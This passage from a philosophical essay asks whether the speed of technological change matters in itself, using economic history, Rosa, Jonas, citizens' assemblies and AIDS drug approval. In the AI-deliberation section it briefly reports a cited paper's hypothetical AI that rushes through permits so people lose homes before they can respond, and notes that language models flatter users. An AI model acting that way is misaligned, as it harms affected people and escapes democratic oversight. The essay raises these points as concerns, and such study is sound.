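Allen explains the pause in wage growth with a model in which new technology raised the demand for capital. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and owners reinvested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. Like Polanyi, Allen describes one process outrunning another. But in Allen's model the high profits also paid for the investment that later raised wages, so it isn't obvious that a slower revolution would have caused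 less hardship overall.

Other economic historians dispute the figures or what they mean. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's sources show, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the prices of what workers bought, such as food, changed at a different rate from the prices of what they made. Measured against the prices of their products, wages roughly kept up with productivity.

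Crafts's other finding matters more for Polanyi's argument. He thinks productivity grew only modestly in this period and that this held wages down. If so, British workers suffered partly because technical progress was too slow, and the period is a poor example of rapid labour-saving technology hurting workers. Allen also mentions causes unrelated to machines, including bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846, though he doubts that they explain much. His figures show that one generation can miss out on most of the gains from a transformation, but they are weaker evidence that its speed was to blame.

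### Three hundred jobs

A hypothetical case can isolate speed better than the history can. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 30 retire each year, and a new machine eliminates 300 posts. The occupation ends up with the same machine and 700 posts whether this takes ten years or two. If the cuts are spread evenly over ten years, employers need only stop hiring, because 300 people will retire in that time. If they happen over two years, only 60 people retire and employers dismiss the other 240.

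If the fall takes *T* years, the number of dismissals is 300 − 30*T*, until *T* reaches ten. Employers dismiss 150 people if the fall takes five years and nobody if it takes ten, so stretching it to twenty would not help the existing workers. Retraining can also prevent dismissals. If another 120 workers a year could be persuaded to retrain and leave for other occupations, employers could shed all 300 posts in two years without dismissing anyone. This illustrates Polanyi's point about comparing the rate of change with the rate of adjustment, and a government can try to change either rate.

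The slow route also harms people, because it closes the occupation to new recruits for ten years, though those people are harder to identify. On the fast route, if employers dismiss their newest workers first, about 30 people a year still retire after the second year, and employers hire 240 replacements by the end of the tenth. Losing a job usually hurts more than not getting one, because people build their lives around the jobs they have. But a school-leaver in year four might reasonably prefer the fast route.

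Both routes lead to 700 posts at year ten, but there is still reason to prefer one to the other, so the rate of a change can matter independently of its end state.

The 240 dismissals don't show that the rate matters independently of its consequences, because they are consequences of the fast route. A defender of the outcome view can count them even though they occur in years one and two rather than year ten. Temporal neutrality, which holds that a year of unemployment matters as much at the start of a transition as at the end, requires her to count them in full.

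If all 240 people moved straight into jobs they liked as much, at the same pay and in the same town, and none of them minded moving, it is hard to see what would still be wrong with making the change in two years. The fast route was therefore worse because of the harm done along the way.

Polanyi's judgements fit this reading, because he favoured slowing a change only when it helped people to adjust. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire began topping up low wages out of local taxes, and other counties copied them. Allen says that the system paid men to stay in the countryside and reduced migration to the towns, so it slowed the move to industry. Polanyi still thought it a disaster, because he believed that it left the rural poor dependent and degraded.

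Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote the foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, points out that rapid change destroys old safety nets before people have built new ones. He blames the speed of Russia's market reforms in the 1990s for much of what followed, when the economy shrank by almost half and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. Yet he praises East Asian governments for taking care to preserve social cohesion while their economies grew rapidly and poverty fell. He also complains that Russia privatised before it had the necessary laws and institutions, which is a complaint about the order of the reforms as much as their speed.

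### Rosa on acceleration and alienation

Speed matters beyond such harms only if fast change has a fault that remains when everyone keeps a job and an income. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks it does. In *Social Acceleration* (2005) he describes how machines, social arrangements and daily life have sped up in modern societies. Sons once did the same work as their fathers. Later a man could expect to keep one occupation for life, and now many people have several. On this account, the ten-year route in the example is gentler because it lets an occupation shrink as one generation leaves it, without upsetting anyone's working life.

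Rosa argues in *Alienation and Acceleration* (2010) that this speed estranges people from places, things, other people, and their own actions. Getting to know anything takes time. Someone who keeps and repairs her own bicycle for twenty years knows its faults and feels that it is hers, while someone who replaces a phone every two years barely learns how it works. If jobs, neighbours and tools all change this quickly, people can be busy and prosperous in a world that means little to them. In *Resonance* (2016), he calls what they are missing resonance, a relation that nobody can produce on demand, in which something moves a person, she responds to it, and the encounter changes her.

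Whether Rosa's argument shows that speed matters apart from its effects depends on how acceleration and alienation are connected. If acceleration causes alienation, as noise causes headaches, then alienation is just one more harm along the path. An outcome theorist who thinks that a good life includes more than health, money and freedom can count it too. Rosa's argument then resembles Polanyi's, except that the harm is less visible.

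No technique could give two people a twenty-year friendship in a week, because the years are part of what such a friendship is. If a person's relation to their work or home town is similar, a society that changes everything every two years rules out such relations by definition. The pace of change would then matter at least partly in itself, and not only for its results. But this argument supports only the value of having some things that last, and a society could replace its machines very quickly while leaving people their friends, homes and choirs. It also doesn't settle how soon a parliament should respond to a new technology, since new laws can upset settled lives as well as protect them.

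Rosa offers resonance, a way of relating to the world, as the answer to acceleration. He doesn't recommend slowness for its own sake, and a slower ambulance, for example, would give nobody more resonance. So even in his argument, speed matters only because of how it affects people's relation to the world.

Rosa's critics doubt that the relation is as general as he suggests. Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Pressed for Time* (2015) that machines do not impose one pace on everybody, and that how rushed people feel depends heavily on their working hours, family duties and sex. If she is right, fairer working hours might relieve more of the distress than slower technology would. Others object that resonance is too vague to separate good relations from bad ones, since a crowd at a fascist rally may feel deeply moved. Rosa answers that such a crowd hears only an echo of itself,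 whereas resonance requires something with a voice of its own.

Slowness can estrange people too. Javier Auyero studied residents of a polluted shantytown who had waited years for the authorities to move them and had little sense that the state would respond to anything they did. A young person stuck in a village where nothing changes may feel much the same. Rosa can call this alienation too, but then pace is only one of its several causes, and sometimes the problem is slowness rather than speed.

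### Jonas on speed and correction

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas contrasts modern technology with evolution. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so it can make countless mistakes without any one of them putting everything at risk. Modern technology advances quickly, in a few enormous steps. People choose the first step freely, but it commits them to the next, and the pace leaves them less and less time to correct mistakes. Jonas concludes that people have a special duty to be careful at the beginning.

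In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that technical change keeps altering the conditions in which people act, so what they learned from the last step may not apply to the next. This goes beyond Collingridge's point that people learn a technology's effects too late to change it easily. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that our power to act grows exponentially while our power to foresee the results tends to shrink. He therefore told decision-makers to give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, and never to make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action".

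Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, a Swedish ethicist, makes a milder argument of this kind about AI in the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *The importance of letting things take their time*. Her reasons for slowing AI's introduction are instrumental: she wants people to have time to detect and reduce injustice, discrimination and loss of trust.

Jonas's argument is harder to classify. His ban on gambling with humanity does not depend on how the gamble turns out, so a generation that took the risk and survived would still have done wrong, much like the drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. He also does not base the ban on how much people would enjoy the future. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas thought existence itself ought to be preferred to nothingness. Every living thing strives to keep itself alive, and he took this as evidence that value is part of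 nature and does not depend on human preferences.

Speed, however, matters to Jonas only because it takes away the chance to correct mistakes, which can put humanity at risk. He would not object to the speed of a technology that was easy to reverse, or that could do no worse than bankrupt its investors. His reason for avoiding certain gambles does not depend on their actual outcomes, but his reason for thinking that fast technologies are likely to be among them is instrumental. The argument has little bearing on the 240 dismissed workers, whose losses are serious but do not threaten the species.

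Critics can attack either half. Each creature's striving to stay alive may show that its life is valuable to it, but much more argument is needed to show that everyone else has a duty to keep life going. The duty not to risk extinction may not need this foundation anyway. Someone who cares only about expected results can say that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs most benefits.

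The rule of caution is also hard to apply when every option is dangerous. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulating a technology and leaving it alone both carry risks. He was writing about precaution in general, but the point applies to Jonas when a technology might prevent a catastrophe. If a new way of making vaccines could stop a deadly pandemic but could also help someone start one, we can forecast disaster from going fast and from going slowly.

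The link between speed and correction is also weaker than Jonas supposed. He had reason to fear changes that people cannot reverse, but some of those come slowly. Engineers may spend ten years building a dam, and once it floods the valley, the villages there are gone for good. A firm, by contrast, can release a phone app in a month and withdraw it in a day. Fast technologies can also speed up corrections, as when a company sends a repair to every copy of a program overnight.

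## Do people have a claim to time to deliberate before a technology is entrenched?

Suppose a dam floods a valley, and every villager moves into a better house than the one he lost. The villagers may still complain that the engineers poured the concrete before anyone in the valley could discuss the plan. None of them is worse off, so their complaint must be that they had no say in something that changed their lives.

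Political theorists have made parts of a similar argument about fast social change. The version below puts those parts together and applies them to technology, so it is a reconstruction:

1. When a change will reshape the conditions of life that people share, those people have a claim to a real chance to take part in deciding about it.
2. A real chance takes some minimum amount of time.
3. If a technology becomes entrenched before that time has passed, people lose the chance.
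4. So whoever spreads a technology that fast, or lets it spread, wrongs them, even if everyone ends up better off.

People can have a chance to take part in a decision without having the power to veto it. Someone who argues against a technology and loses the vote has had that chance, and so has someone who could have voted but stayed home.

### Support for each step

The political theorist William Scheuerman comes close to step 1 in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002). He defends the ideal that fundamental constitutional reform requires broad participation and deliberation, and he worries that rapid social and economic change favours less democratic ways of adapting a constitution. Step 1 also requires the premise that a technology can alter the basic terms of people's lives as deeply as a constitutional amendment can. The car probably did, by changing where people could live, work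 and shop.

People can accept step 1 for different reasons. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists three common justifications for democracy. The first is that it can make the use of power legitimate, so that people have reason to accept a decision they voted against. The second is that it can treat people as equals and protect them from domination. The third is that it can produce better decisions by drawing on what many people know. Only the third is plainly about results. The first two would still be reasons for democracy if a small committee decided just as wisely.

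The best source for the second step is Sheldon Wolin's essay *What Time Is It?* (1997), which a blog post, *Patience and time* (2022), quotes at length. Wolin wrote that deliberation takes time because it usually involves "competing or conflicting but legitimate considerations". Someone can point out a simple mistake quickly, but when both sides have a point, they have to negotiate, and that requires a leisurely pace. Scheuerman made a related claim in his book *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* quotes him as describing liberal democracy as "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time".

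A two-year consultation offers little to people with no free time to take part, such as a nurse with two jobs and small children. *Time is Political* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that many of democracy's current troubles come from citizens' lack of time. So step 2 may require shorter working hours, or pay for those who attend meetings, as well as a later deadline.

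Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that AI systems that produce text and images have spread through workplaces and other institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. Firms are also building them into search engines and communication platforms. He thinks this speed makes the systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

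In *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, Saward (2015) disputes a broader claim, which he finds in Wolin, Rosa and Scheuerman, that democratic politics has fallen behind a faster economy and culture. Governments can regulate some fast-moving things, such as private investment within their borders, and they struggle with some slow ones, such as an ageing population or global warming. Politicians also have some control over tempo. A mayor, for example, can promise immediate answers in public while consulting widely behind the scenes. Saward concludes that nothing very general follows from speed. He seems to be right, but step 3 depends only on the narrower point that some technologies become hard to withdraw before people have had time to decide about them.

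A government that keeps up with a technology can still deny people the chance to deliberate about it. Social Europe argues that acceleration concentrates power in a few ruling-party politicians, who push parliaments and courts aside for slowing decisions down. If a minister permanently bans a device by decree within a week, the device never becomes entrenched, but the public has no more say in the ban than it had in the device's introduction.

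Spanish anti-austerity protesters, quoted by Saward, put the conclusion, step 4, most clearly in a slogan, saying that they would go slowly "because the process is as important as the end". In *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraphs 106 and 107, Pope Leo XIV also favours a slower pace and a politics able to slow things down. Someone could agree with him for reasons of safety alone, without accepting step 4. But the ability to slow things down matters for step 1, because if no government can delay a technology, an assembly that votes for delay has only expressed an opinion.

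### How much time there is

Let *K* be the date by which people know enough about a technology to discuss it sensibly, and *E* the date by which it has become entrenched. Let *D* be the shortest time in which they can deliberate and reach a decision that takes effect. They have a real chance only if

*E* − *K* ≥ *D*.

For example, if the important effects become clear in January 2030 (*K*), the technology becomes entrenched in January 2031 (*E*) and a decision takes eighteen months, people have six months less than they need. In practice, *K* and *E* are periods rather than dates, because knowledge and dependence build up gradually.

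The inequality shows that people have no claim to slowness as such. A government can make up the six months by slowing the technology's spread, but it can also pay for earlier research into the technology's effects or find a quicker way to deliberate. It might also require designs that are easy to withdraw, which would make *E* come much later. The argument supports slowing a technology only when these other measures don't make up the six months.

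Two well-known citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations, give some idea of *D*. Ireland's met for the first time on 15 October 2016, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. Its first subject was the Eighth Amendment, which since 1983 had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The members spent five weekends on it between November and April. Their report went to parliament on 29 June 2017, eight and a half months after the first meeting. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations that autumn, and about 66% of voters chose to repeal the amendment on 25 May 2018, nineteen months after the first meeting.

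France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and first met on 4 October 2019. Strikes and then the Covid lockdown interrupted its seven sessions. The members adopted 149 proposals on 21 June 2020, after eight and a half months, and President Macron accepted all but three of them eight days later. The resulting Climate and Resilience Law was enacted on 22 August 2021, more than twenty-two months after the first meeting, and it weakened or left out many of the proposals. The members had already met again in February 2021 to judge how the government had treated their work, and they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Many of them evidently felt that they had little influence, even though they had had plenty of time to deliberate.

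*D* is longer than the ten days or so in total that the 99 Irish members spent discussing abortion. More than two million people voted in the referendum, and they needed the months of press coverage, parliamentary hearings and campaigning to make up their own minds.

Neither case establishes a minimum time for deliberation. Irish voters had already argued about the Eighth Amendment for more than thirty years, and an unfamiliar question might have taken them longer to decide. A country in an emergency could presumably decide faster. Still, if a careful public decision takes about a year and a half to two years, most past technologies left enough time for one. Cars, for example, took decades to reshape cities. People had too little say over them because they learned of the effects late and because many had no political voice. The argument about pace applies mainly to technologies that become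 entrenched within two or three years of their effects becoming clear.

### Innovations nobody voted on

The zip fastener spread without public debate, and few people think it needed one. This is consistent with the argument for a claim to deliberate, because the zip did not reshape the conditions people share. Electricity did reshape them, yet hardly anyone today believes that its arrival wronged their great-grandparents. If people have a claim to deliberate about such technologies, societies have been violating it for two centuries almost without complaint.

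Public bodies did decide about some of these technologies. In nineteenth-century Britain, a railway company generally needed an Act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell. But most adults could not vote for that Parliament, so this history offers only limited reassurance to someone who accepts step 1. She can also say that our satisfaction with electricity shows only that it turned out well, not that people in 1900 had a say in it.

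A defender of free markets might answer that people had their chance to deliberate as customers, since nobody had to buy a lamp or a car. But a buyer decides only whether to own a car in the town as it is. If enough of her neighbours buy cars, the town may close its tramlines and move its shops to the ring road, and then someone who preferred the tram may have to buy a car as well. Individual purchases can therefore add up to a result that no one chose and that many people would have voted against.

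The objection does show that the claim has to be modest. People cannot have a right to approve every invention before it goes on sale, because nobody knows yet which inventions will matter. Collingridge's example of the car in 1908 shows how little they may know. At most, they can claim that there should still be time to act once the effects are visible.

### Those who profit from delay

Time spent deliberating usually helps those who benefit from the status quo. Wolin thought deliberation preserves things, and his example was the series of failed attempts to settle the secession crises before the American Civil War. *Patience and time* calls this a curious choice, since enslaved people's labour made the leisure to deliberate possible. The post adds that Mario Feit has criticised Wolin for overlooking impatience as a democratic virtue, which has a long history in the American civil rights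 movement. Scheuerman likewise records that suffragists and campaigners against child labour complained about how hard it was to amend the US Constitution.

The secession negotiations are evidence against delay in general, but not against the argument in steps 1 to 4. The people with most at stake were enslaved and had no part in the talks. Those years gave them no chance to deliberate, so the arrangement was wrong by step 1's own standard. *Two Slowness-es of Democracy* (Brooklyn Rail, 2017) distinguishes slowness that is part of democracy's design, because public deliberation takes time, from slowness that is a symptom of democracy's failure. Citizens have good reason to be impatient if a legislature spends three years blocking a bill without discussing it.

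Even genuine deliberation favours somebody, and whom it favours depends on what happens to the technology in the meantime. If a firm can keep selling its product while an assembly meets, a long discussion helps the firm, because the product may have become entrenched by the time the members vote. The firm's older competitors benefit from the delay if the government suspends sales.

One reason to prefer the suspension is that it leaves the public more to decide, since a country can usually adopt a technology later but cannot easily give it up after coming to depend on it. This reason is weaker when waiting does irreparable damage. Social Europe, which generally favors slow democracy, says that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime.

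### Whose deliberation counts

Ireland's voters were deciding about their own constitution, so it was fairly clear who should take part. It is much less clear who should take part in deciding about a technology that one country develops and the whole world uses. The Irish could also deliberate for nineteen months about an AI system without delaying its developers in California.

Ovadya and colleagues say an organiser has to settle this at the start. They say a democratic process needs a remit (the question to be answered) and a constituent population, usually represented by people chosen by lot. They think such processes can work for populations of any size, including the whole world, but one of their examples falls far short of that. The AI company Anthropic recruited a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for a model to follow, and later used one of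 the resulting clauses in training a model that it released. People elsewhere who use that model had no part in the exercise.

Often the question can be divided, so that a town decides whether its schools use a technology and a country decides whether its courts do, without waiting for anyone else. This doesn't work for a technology that affects everyone as soon as it exists anywhere, such as a new kind of weapon. If step 1 is right, people in other countries have a claim against the government of the country building it. No existing institution could give all of them a real chance to take part, which makes the claim hard to satisfy but doesn't show that it is false.

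People who are not yet born pose a harder problem. An entrenched technology will shape their lives too, but they cannot take part in the deliberation, however long it lasts. Taken strictly, steps 1 and 3 would imply that every lasting change is wrong, however slowly it happens. A defender of the argument therefore has to hold either that only people alive at the time have the claim, or that later people have a claim to revise what they inherit. The second option seems better, but it shifts the emphasis from time to reversibility. Later generations would have a stronger complaint about a technology that was adopted slowly but can never be withdrawn than about one that was adopted quickly but that they can withdraw.

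### When to stop talking

Opponents of a technology can always ask for another report, so without a rule for ending the discussion, a claim to deliberate would let them delay the technology forever. That would amount to a right to veto it, which step 1 does not establish.

A claim to time for deliberation needs a limit, just as a defendant's right to a fair trial doesn't allow endless adjournments. By analogy, the public has had enough time once people have been able to learn what is at stake, raise objections, hear them answered, and then vote. After that, anyone who wants more time needs a further reason, such as new evidence of danger. This standard is vague, but so is the standard for trials, and judges manage to apply it.

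It also matters who sets the timetable and when. If parliament chooses the closing date after the debate has begun, each side will press for the date that suits it. Ovadya and colleagues describe arrangements that avoid some of this pressure. An organisation can commit in advance to start a binding public process whenever a stated condition is met. It can also make the resulting decision binding for a fixed period, such as two years, or until a particular event, such as an AI model passing a certain test. A government could likewise make a suspension lapse on a set date unless the public votes to renew it. Anyone who wanted further delay would then have to argue for it, because failing to decide would end the suspension.

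### Deliberating faster with AI

According to a text from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), politicians who face fast social change can either speed up politics and lose some of the deliberation, or slow everything else down and lose efficiency. Some researchers hope that AI will help avoid this tradeoff by making *D* much shorter.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that obtains permits for a powerful company's infrastructure project so quickly that many people lose their homes before they can respond democratically. Because human regulators would be too slow to deal with such systems, the paper suggests AI agents that act as democratic representatives. These agents would work out what the public would want in new situations without polling it each time, and negotiate limits with the company's system in real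 time.

These agents would need a record of what people value. In one method the paper recommends, a language model first interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a girl who asks for advice. Some participants initially wanted the chatbot to tell her "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the interviewer asked why, they expressed concerns such as her chance to talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another. The researchers used these judgments to build a moral graph, a network that shows which values people consider wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

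That is an impressive figure, but it concerns an exercise in which people answered questions for themselves about a known case. It doesn't show that they would accept the decisions of an agent that applied their answers to a case they had never heard of. Most people accept that members of parliament vote on matters their constituents have never considered, but voters can question a member and remove her at the next election. Edelman and colleagues criticise the lack of accountability of agents in earlier schemes for predicting public preferences. They want their own agents to give reasons that people can inspect, but they list as an open question how such agents could stay legitimate at speeds too high for human oversight.

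In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that people need time to understand other points of view, revise their beliefs and reach an accommodation, and that deliberation loses its democratic value if this work is compressed. They think AI should make information easier to get and leave the thinking to citizens. It could translate between participants, summarise thousands of contributions or keep a large discussion civil. In one experiment they describe, a language model suggested ways to rephrase messages in conversations between political opponents, which improved mutual understanding without changing anyone's views on policy. In another, a chatbot asked people to set out the arguments for their own position, and fewer of them ended up with extreme views.

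Enríquez and colleagues caution that such tools have worked in well-designed settings and may not yet work reliably elsewhere. Language models tend to flatter users, and their summaries give too little space to minority opinions. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, adds that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. He calls much of the current work an "engineers' democracy" that produces better surveys instead of deliberation.

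The claim that nobody can speed up the thinking is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it. Enríquez and colleagues rely on research into deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue and often change their minds. These polls usually last only a weekend, and they don't show how long deliberation has to take. Perhaps a month of well-run deliberation could achieve what the Irish Assembly achieved in five months.

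AI could save some of the nineteen months. With it, staff could prepare briefings and sort public submissions in days, and thousands of people could hold small discussions at the same time, leaving less for the later campaign to do. These uses would shorten *D* without anyone thinking less, whereas Edelman and colleagues' agents would shorten it by letting citizens skip the thinking, at least about the case at hand.

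### Part of legitimacy or a means to it

Suppose that in October 2016 a computer had predicted exactly what the Irish Assembly would recommend and how the country would vote, and that parliament had changed the constitution that week. Ireland would have had the same law much sooner, and many women would not have had to travel to Britain for an abortion. If time to deliberate is only a means to a good decision, this would have been a clear improvement.

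Many people would still feel that Irish voters had lost something, because a correct prediction of their decision is not their decision. Enríquez and colleagues similarly worry that a consensus produced by an AI system without human deliberation would lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and creates the conditions for it to be binding. Civic learning is an outcome that a better computer course might also produce. But a course would not settle whether an agreement binds people, which is a question of legitimacy.

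Someone who cares only about outcomes will suspect that we react this way because, in real life, such predictions are unreliable and governments would abuse them. That may well be part of the explanation. If we add that every voter trusted the computer and was glad of the early result, the feeling of loss weakens, and for some readers it may disappear. But if the voters had agreed beforehand to let the computer decide, they would have taken part by choosing how to decide.

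Time matters to legitimacy only because taking part matters, and people need time to take part. If they could think, talk and vote ten times as fast with nothing lost, two months would be enough for what now takes nineteen, and nobody could object to losing the other seventeen. Legitimacy therefore requires no fixed number of months. But human deliberation, like preparing a legal defence, is an activity that happens over time, so taking away the time takes away the activity. In that sense time is constitutive of legitimacy, as claim (c) says, and not only a means to a good result.

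This conclusion depends on step 1. Someone who values democracy only because it tends to produce good decisions will value time to deliberate only for the same reason, and nothing in steps 2 to 4 should change her mind. For someone who accepts step 1, the villagers have a complaint despite their better houses, even if they would have voted for the dam. On this view, their complaint is much stronger if they would have voted against it.

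## Can a response come too early, or a slowdown wrong those who are waiting?

A government that suspends a new technology while the public discusses it keeps some people waiting, and if the technology is a medicine, some of them may die before the discussion ends. The arguments so far, about overdue debts, ignored warnings and lost chances to deliberate, have mostly supported the claims of people whom a technology harms or who want a say in it. People who want the technology sooner can use several of them too.

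### Waiting for AIDS drugs

On 11 October 1988 about 1,500 activists gathered at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* calls this the first national action by ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) quotes the activists' complaint, in their handbook, that most drugs took eight to ten years to test, far longer than many untreated people with AIDS would live. ACT UP wanted the agency to speed up its tests, not drop them. "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker," it said, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025).

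Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, explains why testing took so long. Since 1962, companies had needed to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They looked for a safe dose in a small group (Phase I), tested effectiveness in several hundred patients (Phase II), and then ran trials with thousands (Phase III). About 29% of drugs went no further than Phase I and another 39% failed in Phase II, so more than half of the drugs that got through Phase I failed in Phase II.

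The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules. In 1987 it clarified when desperately ill patients could take promising drugs that were still in trials, but by July 1988 it had granted only one of four such requests for AIDS drugs. That autumn it announced that companies could apply for approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase II. ACT UP wanted the agency to go further and proposed a "parallel track", in which people who could not join a trial and had no other treatment would get the drug while the trial went on.

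Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute that led AIDS research, at first disagreed. He thought that well-run trials would help more people in the long run, and researchers feared that few patients would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. The activists persuaded him that the trials would be protected if the parallel track were limited to people who could not join one, and he endorsed the idea in June 1989. That September the government released the drug ddI to patients who could not join a trial and whom the standard drug, AZT, had failed or made ill. According to Levi, this was a little later than the activists had hoped and a little sooner than some regulators thought wise.

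ACT UP also objected to who was deciding how long patients should wait. In its programme for reform, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, it demanded voting seats for people from the AIDS community on every body that made decisions about AIDS research. Its objection resembles King's objection to people who set the timetable for someone else's freedom. More seats would have partly met ACT UP's objection even if the drugs had arrived no sooner.

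### A claim to unapproved drugs

The Abigail Alliance, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, later asked for more than the parallel track. It wanted the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to dying patients after Phase I. It told the FDA that further testing was appropriate for patients who had other treatments, but might mean "a delay that is fatal" for its own members. The FDA refused, and the Alliance went to court.

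A divided panel of judges sided with the patients in May 2006. FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports that the full court overruled the panel by eight votes to two. In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the majority held that the Constitution does not protect such a right, because access to experimental drugs is not deeply rooted in American history and tradition. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

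The ruling does not settle whether the patients had a moral claim. The majority said that Congress and the FDA could still strike the balance the Alliance wanted, and that the Alliance should take its moral arguments to them.

If lateness wrongs people in itself, whether it wrongs these patients depends on what they were owed. They could claim only that the government should not stop a willing company from selling them an experimental drug. No company had a duty to sell them one, and nobody owed them a drug that worked, since such a drug might not exist.

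While a drug awaits approval, the FDA forbids a sale that both the patient and the manufacturer want. This differs from a parliament not funding a promising drug, which withholds a benefit, and from officials leaving asbestos dust uncontrolled, which fails to prevent a harm. If the drug would have worked, a different decision would have saved the patient, just as one would have saved the asbestos worker, although calling the drug a "benefit" makes her loss sound smaller.

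People usually think it is worse to stop a rescue than to fail to attempt one. Stopping someone from throwing a rope to a drowning man is closer to killing him than merely staying on the riverbank. The Alliance relied on a common-law rule that reflects this view, which makes a person liable for preventing others from giving necessary aid. The majority answered that nobody can know whether an untested drug is necessary, and noted that only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval.

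Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. She wrote that, by the majority's reasoning, a driver speeding towards a cliff does not need to brake, because the driver cannot know beforehand whether the car will stop in time.

Rogers is right about the logic, but her example is too favourable to the patients. We know that brakes slow cars, whereas a drug that has only completed Phase I trials is more like an unmarked pedal that probably does nothing and might speed the car up. The driver may still be wise to press it. Someone who stops her needs a good reason, and knowing that similar pedals have sent other cars over the edge sooner can be one.

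The FDA's second reason concerned future patients. If early sales make trials harder to complete, giving today's patients a drug sooner makes future patients wait longer for reliable knowledge of which drugs work. Since either choice makes someone wait, a principle that condemns every delay would condemn whatever the agency did.

The debt argument helps here only if it distinguishes justified delay from unjustified delay. Suppose two countries each take two years to decide on the same drug, which turns out to be useless. In the first, the trial needed the full two years. In the second, officials had the results after one year but left the file unopened for another. Patients in the second country are no worse off, but they have a complaint that patients in the first do not, because their officials had no reason to spend that extra year denying them a drug that, as far as the officials knew,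 might have saved them.

A general slowdown of a technology therefore needs a stronger justification than a refusal to subsidise it, because it stops people from doing what they would otherwise do. A government that paused a technology could still exempt uses for which waiting would be fatal, just as the parallel track gave some patients earlier access to drugs while the trials continued. Such exemptions are harder to make when the people waiting are unknown, as with those whom AI might one day cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Matthew Barnett have estimated the harm that delaying AI would do, but such estimates concern the results of delay rather than whether speed matters in itself.

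### Activists who asked for a slower answer

In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a rise in certain immune cells, if it promised to show later that patients benefited. Harrington (1996), an activist who had helped to win early access, writes that the FDA approved a drug called ddC for use with AZT on thin evidence, and that its maker, Roche, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a trial failed to show that the two drugs together were better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT.

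Roche then prepared to ask for accelerated approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs to reach that stage. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, for less than six months. On 16 June 1994 Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, joined three other AIDS groups in asking the FDA not to invite the application yet. Other activists accused them of trying to destroy accelerated approval. Harrington replied that they were trying to save it by making companies keep their side of the bargain.

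The activists' two campaigns are consistent, because both fit the principle that the FDA should approve a drug when there is enough evidence and should get that evidence as soon as it can. Harrington even applies this principle to ddI. About 16,000 people took the drug through early access, and researchers needed three years to confirm that it helped. He thinks a much larger trial would have confirmed this within six months and made the early-access scheme unnecessary.

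If the 1994 campaign delayed the approval of saquinavir, some patients may have died sooner as a result. By 1996 trials showed that saquinavir, though the weakest of the new drugs, prolonged the lives of people with advanced AIDS when they took it with an older drug. But Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials, and a trial that the activists had helped to design found that a similar drug, ritonavir, halved the risk of death over six months. Harrington, who is judging his own work, calls the campaign a qualified success.

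In *AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (Highleyman, 2021), Gregg Gonsalves, who belonged to both ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group, recalls that activists in 1988 believed the FDA was killing them and that "you just had to put your foot on the gas". In *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, published in The Nation, he rejects the use of that history to argue for loosening the agency's rules further.

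### The pause on recombinant DNA

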